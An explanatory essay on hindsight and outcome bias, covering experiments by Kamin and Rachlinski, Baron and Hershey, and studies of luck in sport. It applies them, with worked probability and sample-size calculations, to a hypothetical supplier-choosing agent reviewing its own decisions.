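Some psychologists now think that hindsight bias is a by-product of useful learning. In a common experiment, people estimate the populations of various countries, learn the true figures and then try to recall their estimates. They tend to remember their estimates as closer to the truth than they were. Gross, Kreis and colleagues, in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, found that this happened even when people learned only other countries' figures. People also got better at estimating the populations of new countries.

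*Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021) reports an online experiment with 292 people. Participants showed hindsight bias whenever they received relevant figures, directly or indirectly, but not when they received no figures or believed the figures were film budgets.

One explanation for hindsight bias is that people don't store most of their old estimates and have to rebuild them from what they know now. Someone who discovers that countries are generally bigger than they thought will raise their next guess, and will also remember their last guess as higher than it was. If this is right, an agent should keep its old estimates somewhere that later learning can't alter, rather than try to stop the learning that causes the bias.

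### The flood at Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a roughly half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator to stay on in winter, when the river is usually frozen and the bridge isn't in use. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river and cause a flood.

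The operator would cost $100,000 each winter, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent a year. The students heard this threshold in the recording and had to estimate the chance themselves. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years, but a retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years.

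One group heard this evidence as members of a planning committee before the winter, and 6 of 25 (24 percent) voted to hire the operator. A second group heard almost the same evidence in a mock trial. They also learned that the city had not hired an operator, and that a loose barge and ice had then jammed under the bridge and flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 15 of 26 (58 percent) still held the city responsible for not hiring an operator.

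A third group heard the trial with additional warnings from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events might have turned out differently. Almost the same share, 14 out of 25 (56 percent), held the city responsible. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the warnings, but the results showed no sign of one.

Some of the gap may have other causes. People are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting, and Kamin and Rachlinski gave no instructions on the burden of proof. The students' estimates also clustered on either side of 10 percent, so some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to match. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since people may underestimate the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. It does show that a precaution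 most people would skip in advance can look obligatory after an accident.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested the same idea in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a farmer houses fruit pickers near a river and spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. Participants who read that a flood had killed a worker and his two children thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than participants who read that the river had stayed low. The difference was much smaller when the same people judged both versions. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence of a real bias, because people who can compare the two cases mostly don't think the outcome should matter.

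### Hedden's defence of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that becoming more confident in hindsight is often perfectly rational. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, considers a reviewer who wants to know how strongly an agent's evidence supported a claim H, such as "A will be late". If S is the degree of support, from 0 to 1, the reviewer shows hindsight bias when

E(*S* | H) > E(*S*)

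So after learning that H is true, the reviewer expects the support for H to have been stronger than they previously thought. Hedden gives two reasons why this can be correct.

The outcome is evidence about what the agent knew. A juror in a case about a derailed train reads a short summary, while a railway employee may have noticed many things that the summary leaves out. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the derailment makes it more likely that those things included signs of danger.

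The other reason applies even to a reviewer who has all the evidence, because it can still be unsure what that evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone calculating the risk that a chemical causes cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the formula gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001. If a person exposed to the chemical then develops the cancer, the first version is probably right.

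A reviewer can calculate how large a shift this argument permits. If it treats S as the probability of H, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) makes each possible value of S more credible in proportion to its size. It follows that E(*S* | H) = E(*S*²)/E(*S*), and so

E(*S* | H) − E(*S*) = Var(*S*)/E(*S*)

where Var(*S*), the variance, measures how unsure the reviewer is about what the evidence supports.

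Suppose the agent's log shows that A was late in 20 of 100 deliveries overall, but in 3 of the 5 with snow in the forecast. Snow was forecast for this delivery too, but the agent isn't sure whether five deliveries are enough to rely on. For simplicity, suppose it is 90 percent confident that the log supports a 20 percent chance of lateness and 10 percent confident that the log supports a 60 percent chance. Its overall estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 percent. After the late delivery, the agent's confidence in the 60 percent figure should rise from 10 to 25 percent (0.1 × 0.6 / 0.24), and its estimate of what the log supported should rise to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 percent.

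A shift of six points is therefore reasonable. If the agent now thinks the log pointed to a 45 percent chance of lateness, the other 15 points of the shift are bias. If the agent had no doubt about how to read the log, the variance would be zero and its estimate shouldn't shift at all.

Hedden's argument about missing evidence applies only when the agent's log has gaps, because an agent with a complete log can't learn anything about its contents from the outcome. If the agent has forgotten what A's manager said on the phone, the late delivery is a slight reason to think that the call was less reassuring than the agent supposes.

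*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post, defends people who, after an event, raise their estimate of the probability they originally gave it. A reader of the post objected that the original probability is a fixed fact, which later events can't change. That is true, but an agent that has forgotten its forecast and didn't write it down can still use the outcome as a clue to what it was. If its guesses about forgotten forecasts were well calibrated, they would be right on average. The errors people made in the Nixon study leaned consistently towards what they believed had happened, which is hard to explain as good reasoning.

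An agent can also easily confuse what it has learned about the world with what it knew before. In an example from Fischhoff and Beyth, someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, replacing each ball. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. The probability of blue was 50 percent before the fifth draw and should be higher afterwards (4/7, or 57 percent, if every mix was equally likely at the start). But 50 percent was still the right estimate at the time.

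For an agent with a full log, the late delivery bears on the different questions in a review as follows.

| Question | Effect of the late delivery |
|---|---|
| What probability did the agent give? | None, because the figure is in the log |
| What evidence did it have? | None, if the log is complete |
| What did that evidence support? | A limited shift if the evidence was hard to interpret, as from 24 to 30 percent in the snow example |
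| How reliable is A now? | An ordinary update, from 80 on time in 100 to 80 in 101 |

Hedden warns that trying to remove hindsight bias may make judgements worse, though he accepts that people can revise their judgements too far after learning an outcome, or revise them to protect their self-esteem. The agent can guard against both problems by recording how it interprets the evidence, including its doubts, before it knows the result. It can then calculate how far to revise that interpretation instead of relying on how obvious the outcome seems.

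### Hindsight in machines

A learning program can store its old estimates exactly, but it can also lose them, because learning changes the internal numbers that produce them. Running today's version on last month's inputs shows what the program would estimate now. To recover an earlier estimate, it needs the one it stored at the time or a saved copy of the earlier version.

Language models can also show hindsight effects like those in people. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and two other models eight experiments from moral and legal psychology, including one on hindsight bias. Across the eight, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so this result is not a guide to current systems.

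A different problem, called lookahead bias, can arise when researchers test a model's forecasts on past events that its training text describes. The model may reproduce the outcome from that text instead of predicting it. In 2024, Sarkar and Vafa proposed testing for this bias with events that nobody could have predicted from the information provided. They found signs of it when language models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. They also pointed out the limits of using prompt instructions to prevent it.

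The same idea can roughly measure the leak. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about events that were as unpredictable as coin tosses, and gets 70 right. The chance of doing that well by guessing is about 1 in 25,000. If the model had the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.7, so *k* is 0.4, or about 40 questions.

Most real events are partly predictable, which makes it harder to measure how much a model's answers rely on later information. Testers can compare a model's accuracy on events from before and after the end of its training data, but a drop may mean the later questions were harder. Search tools can also let in later information, for example when someone has updated an old web page. The safest test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

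An agent built on a language model has the same problem when it reviews its own decisions. If its developers have retrained it on data that includes the late delivery, removing the result from the file won't hide the result from the agent. A copy saved before the delivery could still review the decision without knowing the outcome.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. The judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment had no measurable effect, and they cite earlier studies in which warnings also failed. Encouraging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers didn't work either. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but Roese and Vohs report that the 2004 meta-analysis, which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship.

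Considering other possible outcomes reduces hindsight bias more when people have to give reasons for them. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some then had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their hindsight bias but didn't remove it. The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study only asked people to think about alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed.

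Asking people for too many explanations of how an event could have turned out differently can backfire. In several experiments, people showed less hindsight bias when they gave two explanations than when they gave ten. Ten are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

The kind of alternative the agent imagines also matters. Thinking "if only I had ordered from B" neatly explains the delay, which can make it seem more inevitable. It is better to imagine the same order arriving on time, perhaps because the van started that morning or A had a spare.

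Writing down a forecast in advance preserves the original estimate, but the outcome may still feel predictable. Kneer and Skoczeń found that asking people to estimate the chance of harm before they learned the outcome reduced hindsight bias somewhat. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their questions and planned analysis before they see the results. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, surveyed 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Preregistration had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the researchers said their results were. Rubin notes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that this finding surprised the team at first.

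That survey measured how expected the results felt, not how well people could recover their earlier predictions, and it didn't randomly assign researchers to preregister. It is still a good reason for an agent to look up its forecast before reviewing a decision rather than trust its sense of having known the outcome. The entry for the supplier order should include the 80 percent estimate, the records behind it, any doubts about how to read them and the reasons for rejecting B. Without the evidence, a later reviewer could see what the agent believed but couldn't judge whether that belief was justified.

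The most effective remedy Kneer and Skoczeń tried was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand, which leaves little room for the outcome to change the estimate. The supplier agent can use A's record of 80 in 100 in the same way. However, if an expert works out the figure after the event, hindsight may bias that figure too.

The most direct remedy is to give the evidence to a reviewer who doesn't know what happened. Gordon, relying on accounts from colleagues who served with Israeli intelligence officers, describes an exercise used to train them. Trainees read disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 and estimate the chance of war. Year after year, trainees fail to predict it, although Israelis widely regard the original failure as a scandal. This is anecdotal, and the trainees might be repeating a real mistake,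 but it suggests that the warning signs were less clear than they look now.

Keeping the outcome from a reviewer is difficult in court. Some legal scholars have suggested dividing trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this could work completely, because jurors would realise that there must have been an accident. An agent that reviews only the orders that went wrong has the same problem. It can avoid this by reviewing every order, or a random sample, so that an order's selection for review doesn't indicate how it turned out.

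A software agent can repeat Fischhoff's experiment on itself by giving the same file to two copies of the program, telling only one the outcome, and comparing their estimates over many decisions. The average gap shows how much knowing the outcome affects its reviews. But someone who knows the outcome shouldn't choose what goes into the file. If they include the note about A's driver shortage and leave out the twenty reassuring ones, both copies will conclude that the delay was easy to foresee.

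## Outcome bias, and when a result is evidence about the decision

Even when it can see its original estimates, the agent may rate its choice of A lower because the goods came late. To separate this outcome bias from hindsight bias, an experimenter has to fix the probabilities, so that the only extra information the judge has is the result.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments

Baron and Hershey studied outcome bias in five experiments with American students. In Experiment 1, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation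 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

When the patient made the choice himself, the gap was smaller (1.00 against 0.75). Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success added 0.70 points on average. Every student saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

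In Experiment 2, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate each decision and the arguments for and against it. They suspected that a death on the operating table makes the risk of death stand out as a reason against operating. The ratings moved in that direction when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when a patient had chosen it or in cases about diagnostic tests. Greater attention to the risk therefore explains only part of the bias.

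One of the test cases had a clear right answer, which most students missed. A woman has a 5 percent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to start treatment only if the chance reaches 20 percent. An X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers and give a false alarm in 20 percent of healthy patients, so even a positive result would raise the chance only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The X-ray has risks and cannot change whether they start treatment, so the physician should skip it. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated ordering the X-ray at 16.8 if the woman was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They rated skipping it at −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer.

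A sceptic could object that real physicians know more than a short summary contains, so a death may suggest that they overlooked something. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. When he gambled, the 40 students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

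Even the result of the option he turned down affected the ratings. The supplier agent could make the same mistake if it learned that B had delivered on time that week and then rated its choice of A even lower.

Students in Experiment 4 also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They were told that other hospital staff carried out the operation and that the physician had no control over who did it, so a death could not reflect poor surgical skill on the physician's part. Their predictions were still slightly higher after a good result, by 3.4 points on average, though they gave equal scores in 62 percent of the pairs.

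Afterwards, 29 of 33 students said that results should not count in rating the decision. Baron and Hershey left the other four out of the analysis and still found the bias. One student who thought results should count wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a lasting trait.

In Baron and Hershey's Experiment 5, the better decision-maker lost. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would twice choose a deck of cards and draw one card. If the card was red, the student and the classmate would each win $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. After the first draw, the classmate put the card back, reshuffled and always switched decks for the second.

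Switching away from the mystery deck makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. If every mix was equally likely at the start, a red card raises the chance of drawing another red from that deck to about two-thirds, and a black card lowers it to about one-third. The ordinary deck stays at one-half. A classmate who started with the mystery deck therefore moved to the worse deck after a win and to the better deck after a loss. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them. The table compares these answers with the ones they gave before they knew anything about the classmate's choices.

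| Classmate's first deck and results | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, won both times | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost both times | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won both times | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, lost both times | 2 | 8 | 16 |

### The 2023 replication

Twenty students is a small sample, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case from Experiment 1 with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so they had no earlier rating to remember. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after the patient's death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The patient's own decision scored 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77.

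The corresponding figures in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs are too different for a direct comparison. Before rating the decision, participants in the replication also had to say whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the result.

Unlike the 1988 students, most people in the new sample thought they should take the outcome into account. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 1.08. So some people are influenced by outcomes they think they should ignore, but many more think outcomes should count, at least when asked just after rating a decision.

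Some remedies change what the judge considers first. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias when their attention was drawn to a decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision. Some scientific journals go further with registered reports, where reviewers assess a study's plan before anyone knows the results. The supplier agent can likewise grade each order from its log before it looks up whether the goods arrived on time.

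### Lucky goals and home runs

Outcome bias also affects professionals whose jobs depend on judging performance well. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football (soccer) shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. According to an article about the research in The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. The researchers matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players.

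Journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. According to UTS (2019), the university where Page worked, a lucky goal helped a player most when it was critical to the result and the player was not yet established. The extra playing time is better evidence of bias than the ratings are. A journalist may reasonably count a goal as part of a player's contribution that day, but a coach choosing the next team needs to know who will play well, and the scorers did no better afterwards.

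Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, found the same pattern in American baseball. He examined 15,703 balls that came down within 20 feet of the outfield wall, where a slight difference in distance separates a home run from an out. Players who hit home runs were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game than players whose balls fell short. There was no such gap in the games before the hit, which suggests the two groups were alike to begin with.

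The advantage shrank over time but lasted at least ten games. It was smaller under more experienced managers, possibly because they knew more about their players or had noticed their own bias. It was larger for white players than for players from racial minorities.

*Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people overestimated how much skill and effort contributed to results and underestimated the role of chance. That would explain why a scout might mistake a player's lucky bounce for talent.

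### Judging one's own decisions

Baron and Hershey suggested that people also judge their own decisions by results. They based this partly on earlier experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task they had chosen. People usually find it easier to criticise someone else's choice than their own, so the bias might have been weaker when they judged their own decisions.

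Coaches provide a test of outcome bias because they choose their own line-ups and tactics. *The Blame Game*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by the economist Joseph Price, describes his analysis with two colleagues of more than 20,000 NBA basketball games. Coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had almost the same record over the five games before and the five games after.

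Coaches also reacted to the other team's luck with free throws, which are unobstructed shots after a foul. A coach can influence how many free throws the opponents take but has almost no control over the share that go in. When the opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starting lineup for the next game. The opponents' free-throw percentage was almost unrelated to the betting market's forecast of the score, so it was hard to predict.

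*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011), an earlier version of the research, covered 5,661 professional American football games. It measured how often each team passed the ball rather than running with it, and found that this balance was more than twice as persistent from one week to the next after a win as after a loss. Coaches kept the same balance more often after narrow wins than after narrow losses, and responded as much to results they should have expected as to surprises. They even changed their attacking tactics when the defence had caused the loss.

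Lefgren and colleagues explain this with a model in which a coach has two possible game plans and uses the score to judge whether the current one is better. An unbiased coach applies Bayes' theorem to the winning or losing margin, which already includes the fact of winning or losing. A biased coach counts that fact a second time. Leaving out the chance that conditions change between games, the coach's odds on the current plan become

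odds after the game = odds before × evidence from the margin × *b* (after a win), or ÷ *b* (after a loss)

where *b* is 1 for an unbiased coach and larger for a biased one. Suppose that after a one-point game, the margin alone would leave a coach 55 percent sure of the plan, whichever team won. If *b* is 1.5, the coach will be 65 percent sure after winning and 45 percent sure after losing, and will change the plan only after the loss. The bias matters most for close games and undecided coaches. After a heavy defeat, the margin would usually lead an unbiased coach to the same decision.

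*Replication* (2023), a follow-up on the basketball study, confirmed the result and found the same bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time. The economists estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per season for a basketball team, according to BYU, their university. But a coach who knows that a loss was bad luck may still change the line-up, because being seen to act may be safer if team owners fire coaches for losing.

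In a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst, which Lefgren and colleagues summarise, students who had no owners to please chose between two investments. Most picked the one with the clearly higher expected return. They then learned how their choice had done, rated their decision and chose again. They gave higher ratings after a good return. After a bad return, 23 percent switched to the investment with the lower average return, compared with 2 percent after a good one.

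A natural experiment in Switzerland suggests that success can also do harm by making people complacent. *Outcome bias in self-evaluations* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2022) compared learner drivers who had narrowly passed the theory exam with those who had narrowly failed it. Those who narrowly passed were significantly less likely to pass the practical exam several months later. They may have taken the pass as proof that they had prepared well enough. But learners who failed had to study for the theory exam again, and the extra study could also have helped them, whatever they thought of their first attempt.

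### When a result is evidence

A result can legitimately change the score for a decision when the reviewer doesn't know everything about how the agent made it. Suppose the agent once chose between two other suppliers, one on time in 80 percent of weeks and the other in 60 percent. It remembers which firm it ordered from but has lost the records and no longer knows which firm was which. It is 80 percent sure that its reasoning was sound, meaning that it read the records correctly and picked the better firm. Otherwise, it misread them and picked the worse one. If the delivery was late, Bayes' theorem gives

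P(sound | late) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

If the delivery was on time, the agent's confidence rises to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.64 / 0.76, or about 84 percent. A failure changes its confidence more, lowering it to about 67 percent, because failures are rarer. Before the delivery, the agent expects success with a probability of 76 percent, so its confidence afterward will average 80 percent, the same as before (0.76 × 84.2 + 0.24 × 66.7 = 80). An agent that lowers its confidence after failures but ignores successes will therefore tend to lose confidence in sound reasoning.

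How much one result matters depends on how differently sound and unsound reasoning perform. In this example, unsound reasoning fails twice as often (40 percent against 20 percent), so a failure halves the odds that the reasoning was sound, from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. For a task such as a long sum, which sound reasoning might get right 99 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 10 percent, a failure would cut the agent's confidence that its reasoning was sound from 80 percent to about 4 percent. If sound and unsound reasoning failed equally often, the agent could not learn from the result which one it had used.

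Baron and Hershey think that someone who knows only that a disaster happened, such as a space-shuttle accident, can reasonably start by suspecting bad decisions. They add that people may still give results too much weight in such cases. An agent whose confidence fell from 80 to 40 percent after the late delivery would be right to lower it, but not by nearly that much.

The original order from A is different, because the agent still has the file. The file shows that the agent read both suppliers' records correctly and picked the better one, and the late delivery doesn't change that. (If the agent had doubts about how to interpret the evidence, the result could justify a small shift, as in the snow example.) Only the estimate of A's on-time rate needs to change, from 80/100 to 80/101. If the agent also lowers its opinion of its reasoning, it counts the delivery twice, much like the coaches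 in the model.

### Rewarding results when effort is hidden

An employer may have good reason to pay for results even though luck affects them. Suppose a firm hires a buyer to choose its suppliers and can't see how carefully the buyer reads the records. Careful reading leads to on-time delivery 80 percent of the time, careless reading 60 percent, and the buyer would need 10 in extra pay to make the additional work worthwhile. With a fixed wage, the buyer gains nothing by being careful. A bonus of 50 for each on-time delivery is just enough to justify the work, because careful reading raises the expected bonus by 0.2 × 50 = 10.

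The economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle describes when a reward should depend on a signal such as a result. As The Conversation's article puts it, employers should reward imperfect signals to the extent that they are likely to signal performance. Yashiki sets out the condition under which a result should not affect pay. Let *p*(success, *s*) be the probability that the employer sees a success together with some other evidence *s*, and let *p*′ be the rate at which that probability changes as the worker tries harder. The result adds nothing to *s* if

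*p*′(success, *s*) / *p*(success, *s*) = *p*′(failure, *s*) / *p*(failure, *s*)

An outcome passes this test if more effort would change the chances of success and failure by the same proportion. The buyer's case fails when the delivery is the only evidence. Reading carefully instead of carelessly raises the chance of success by a third (from 60 to 80 percent) and halves the chance of failure (from 40 to 20 percent), so the delivery belongs in the pay formula. A shot that has already hit the post passes the test if trying harder makes no difference to where the ball bounces. That is why Gauriot and Page describe the extra rewards for lucky goals as a violation of the principle.

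Even a careful buyer loses a bonus for results in 20 percent of weeks, so a buyer who dislikes risk will want higher pay to make up for it. If the firm could see that the buyer had read the records properly, it could pay for that directly and ignore how the delivery turned out.

A firm can also withhold a bonus without judging that the buyer was careless. If the bonus is large enough, the firm can expect every buyer to be careful, and so attribute a late delivery to bad luck. It still has to withhold the bonus, because buyers who expected to get it either way would have no reason to take care.

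Baron and Hershey make a similar point about punishment. What someone knew is usually hard to find out, so the severity of the harm may be a clue to how negligent they were, and a simple rule that punishes worse harm more heavily may set a clearer example for others. These are reasons to reward or punish by results when the decision itself is hard to inspect. They apply much less to an agent that can read its own log, because it doesn't need to infer from a late delivery whether it checked the figures. In 1992, Baron and Hershey published a further paper on when judging by outcomes is justified.

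### How well an agent knows its own reasons

People aren't always aware that a result has influenced them. In Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students about this, and four said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated the successful cases higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In Experiment 5, only one of the students who showed the bias gave the classmate's results as a reason. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, only about one in six mentioned the outcome.

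An agent's log may have the same weakness, because the reasons the agent recorded may not be the ones that decided its choice. The supplier agent could write that it chose A for its track record when a friendly phone call had swayed it. The late delivery wouldn't help reveal this, because it was equally likely, at 20 percent, whether the agent picked A for its track record, because of the phone call or by tossing a coin.

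A result is evidence of a hidden flaw in a decision only if the flaw changes the chance of success, and even then the evidence may be weak. Suppose the log records that the agent checked for a strike at A before ordering, but there is a 10 percent chance that it skipped the check. An order from A is late 15.8 percent of the time with the check and 20 percent without it. A late delivery therefore lowers the agent's confidence that it made the check only from 90 to about 88 percent. The agent would learn far more by finding out whether A was on strike that week. If a strike had already begun and the check would have revealed it, the agent must have skipped the check or misread the answer.

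The agent can test for hidden influences more directly by changing one thing and making the decision again. To test whether the phone call mattered, it can remove the call from the file and see whether it still picks A, or give B the friendly manager and see whether its preference changes. A software agent can run this test on many copies of itself from the same starting point. A person will remember the first decision, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did, so it is better to give the altered file to a colleague or use new cases. But a colleague's answer shows how the call affects other people, and may not reveal what influenced the person who placed the order.

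## Judging a whole record by sample size and by subtracting known luck

A single late delivery should barely change how much the supplier agent trusts its reasoning. The agent can learn more from a long record, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out as results accumulate. It needs fewer results if it knows the odds of some chance events and subtracts their effect.

### How many results are enough

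Suppose the agent's orders used to arrive on time 60 percent of the time, and it hopes a new way of choosing suppliers will raise this to 80 percent. It plans to place *n* orders and keep the new method if the share that arrive on time passes a threshold. By a common convention, a method no better than the old one should pass only 5 percent of the time, and a method whose true on-time rate is 80 percent should pass 80 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power.

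If the true rate is *p*, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Using the bell curve as an approximation, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the old rate *p*₀ and 0.842 below the hoped-for rate *p*₁. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

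For 60 and 80 percent, *n* is about 33, and the new method passes if 25 or more deliveries are on time. Telling 55 percent from 50 percent takes about 617 results. At one order a week, the agent would need about eight months to collect 33 results and nearly 12 years to collect 617.

These figures assume that the agent already knows the old rate. If it had no records and wanted to compare two suppliers, it would need about 64 orders from each to tell a rate of 80 percent from one of 60 percent. The formula also assumes that results are independent, which is false if one strike delays several orders in a row. The agent should fix *n* in advance, because if it checks after every order and stops as soon as the record looks good enough, a useless method will pass much more than 5 percent of the time.

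When results are amounts rather than successes and failures, the formula becomes roughly

*n* = 6.2 × (standard deviation of one result / difference to detect)²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of results needed, and cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces it ninefold.

### Why the best records are often lucky

An unusually good record usually overstates how good the agent or supplier is. Suppose a region has many suppliers whose true on-time rates average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over 20 deliveries, chance adds a further standard deviation of about 10 points. The best estimate of a supplier's true rate is then

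average of the group + *r* × (supplier's record − average of the group)

where *r* is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from real differences between suppliers. Here *r* is 25 / (25 + 104), or about 0.19. A supplier with 19 on-time deliveries out of 20 has a record of 95 percent but an estimated true rate of only 70 + 0.19 × 25, or about 75 percent. Its next 20 deliveries will probably look worse even if nothing has changed.

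This is regression to the mean, and it also applies to unusually bad results. An agent that changes its method after its worst month will probably do better the next month even without the change, and may wrongly credit the change. The effect shrinks as records grow. With 190 on-time deliveries out of 200, *r* would be about 0.71 and the estimate about 88 percent.

Choosing the best record from a large group makes the problem worse. If 1,000 agents each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right.

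Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* that the top performers can even be less skilled on average than those just below them. This can happen when one success makes the next more likely. Suppose half of a firm's buyers are skilled and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 50 percent of the time. For half the buyers in each group, each week's result is independent of the others. For the rest, the first week's result repeats for all ten weeks, perhaps because a supplier who likes a buyer's first order gives that buyer priority from then on. A buyer with nine successes in ten is 96 percent likely to be skilled. A buyer with ten out of ten is only 64 percent likely to be skilled, because most perfect records belong to buyers whose first success was repeated every week.

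### Testing the agent's probabilities

An agent that writes down a probability with each decision can test those estimates as well as its results. It is well calibrated if events it gives an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, and likewise for its other estimates. Luck affects this test too. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 33 forecasts of 80 percent, anywhere from 66 to 94 percent of them can easily come true.

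A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second comes from error in the estimate. Since it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, the agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

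For supplier A, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.16 on average, and an overconfident forecast of 95 percent scores 0.1825. Judging forecasts by the plain distance between *p* and *o* would reward exaggeration, because a forecast of 80 percent would be off by 0.32 on average and a forecast of 100 percent by only 0.2. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Its penalty for false certainty is much larger, and is infinite when an event forecast as impossible happens.

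Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If the agent orders from A and B equally often, 70 percent of its goods arrive on time. A forecaster who always says 70 percent is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. One who says 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B is also calibrated but scores a better 0.20, because those forecasts distinguish between the suppliers.

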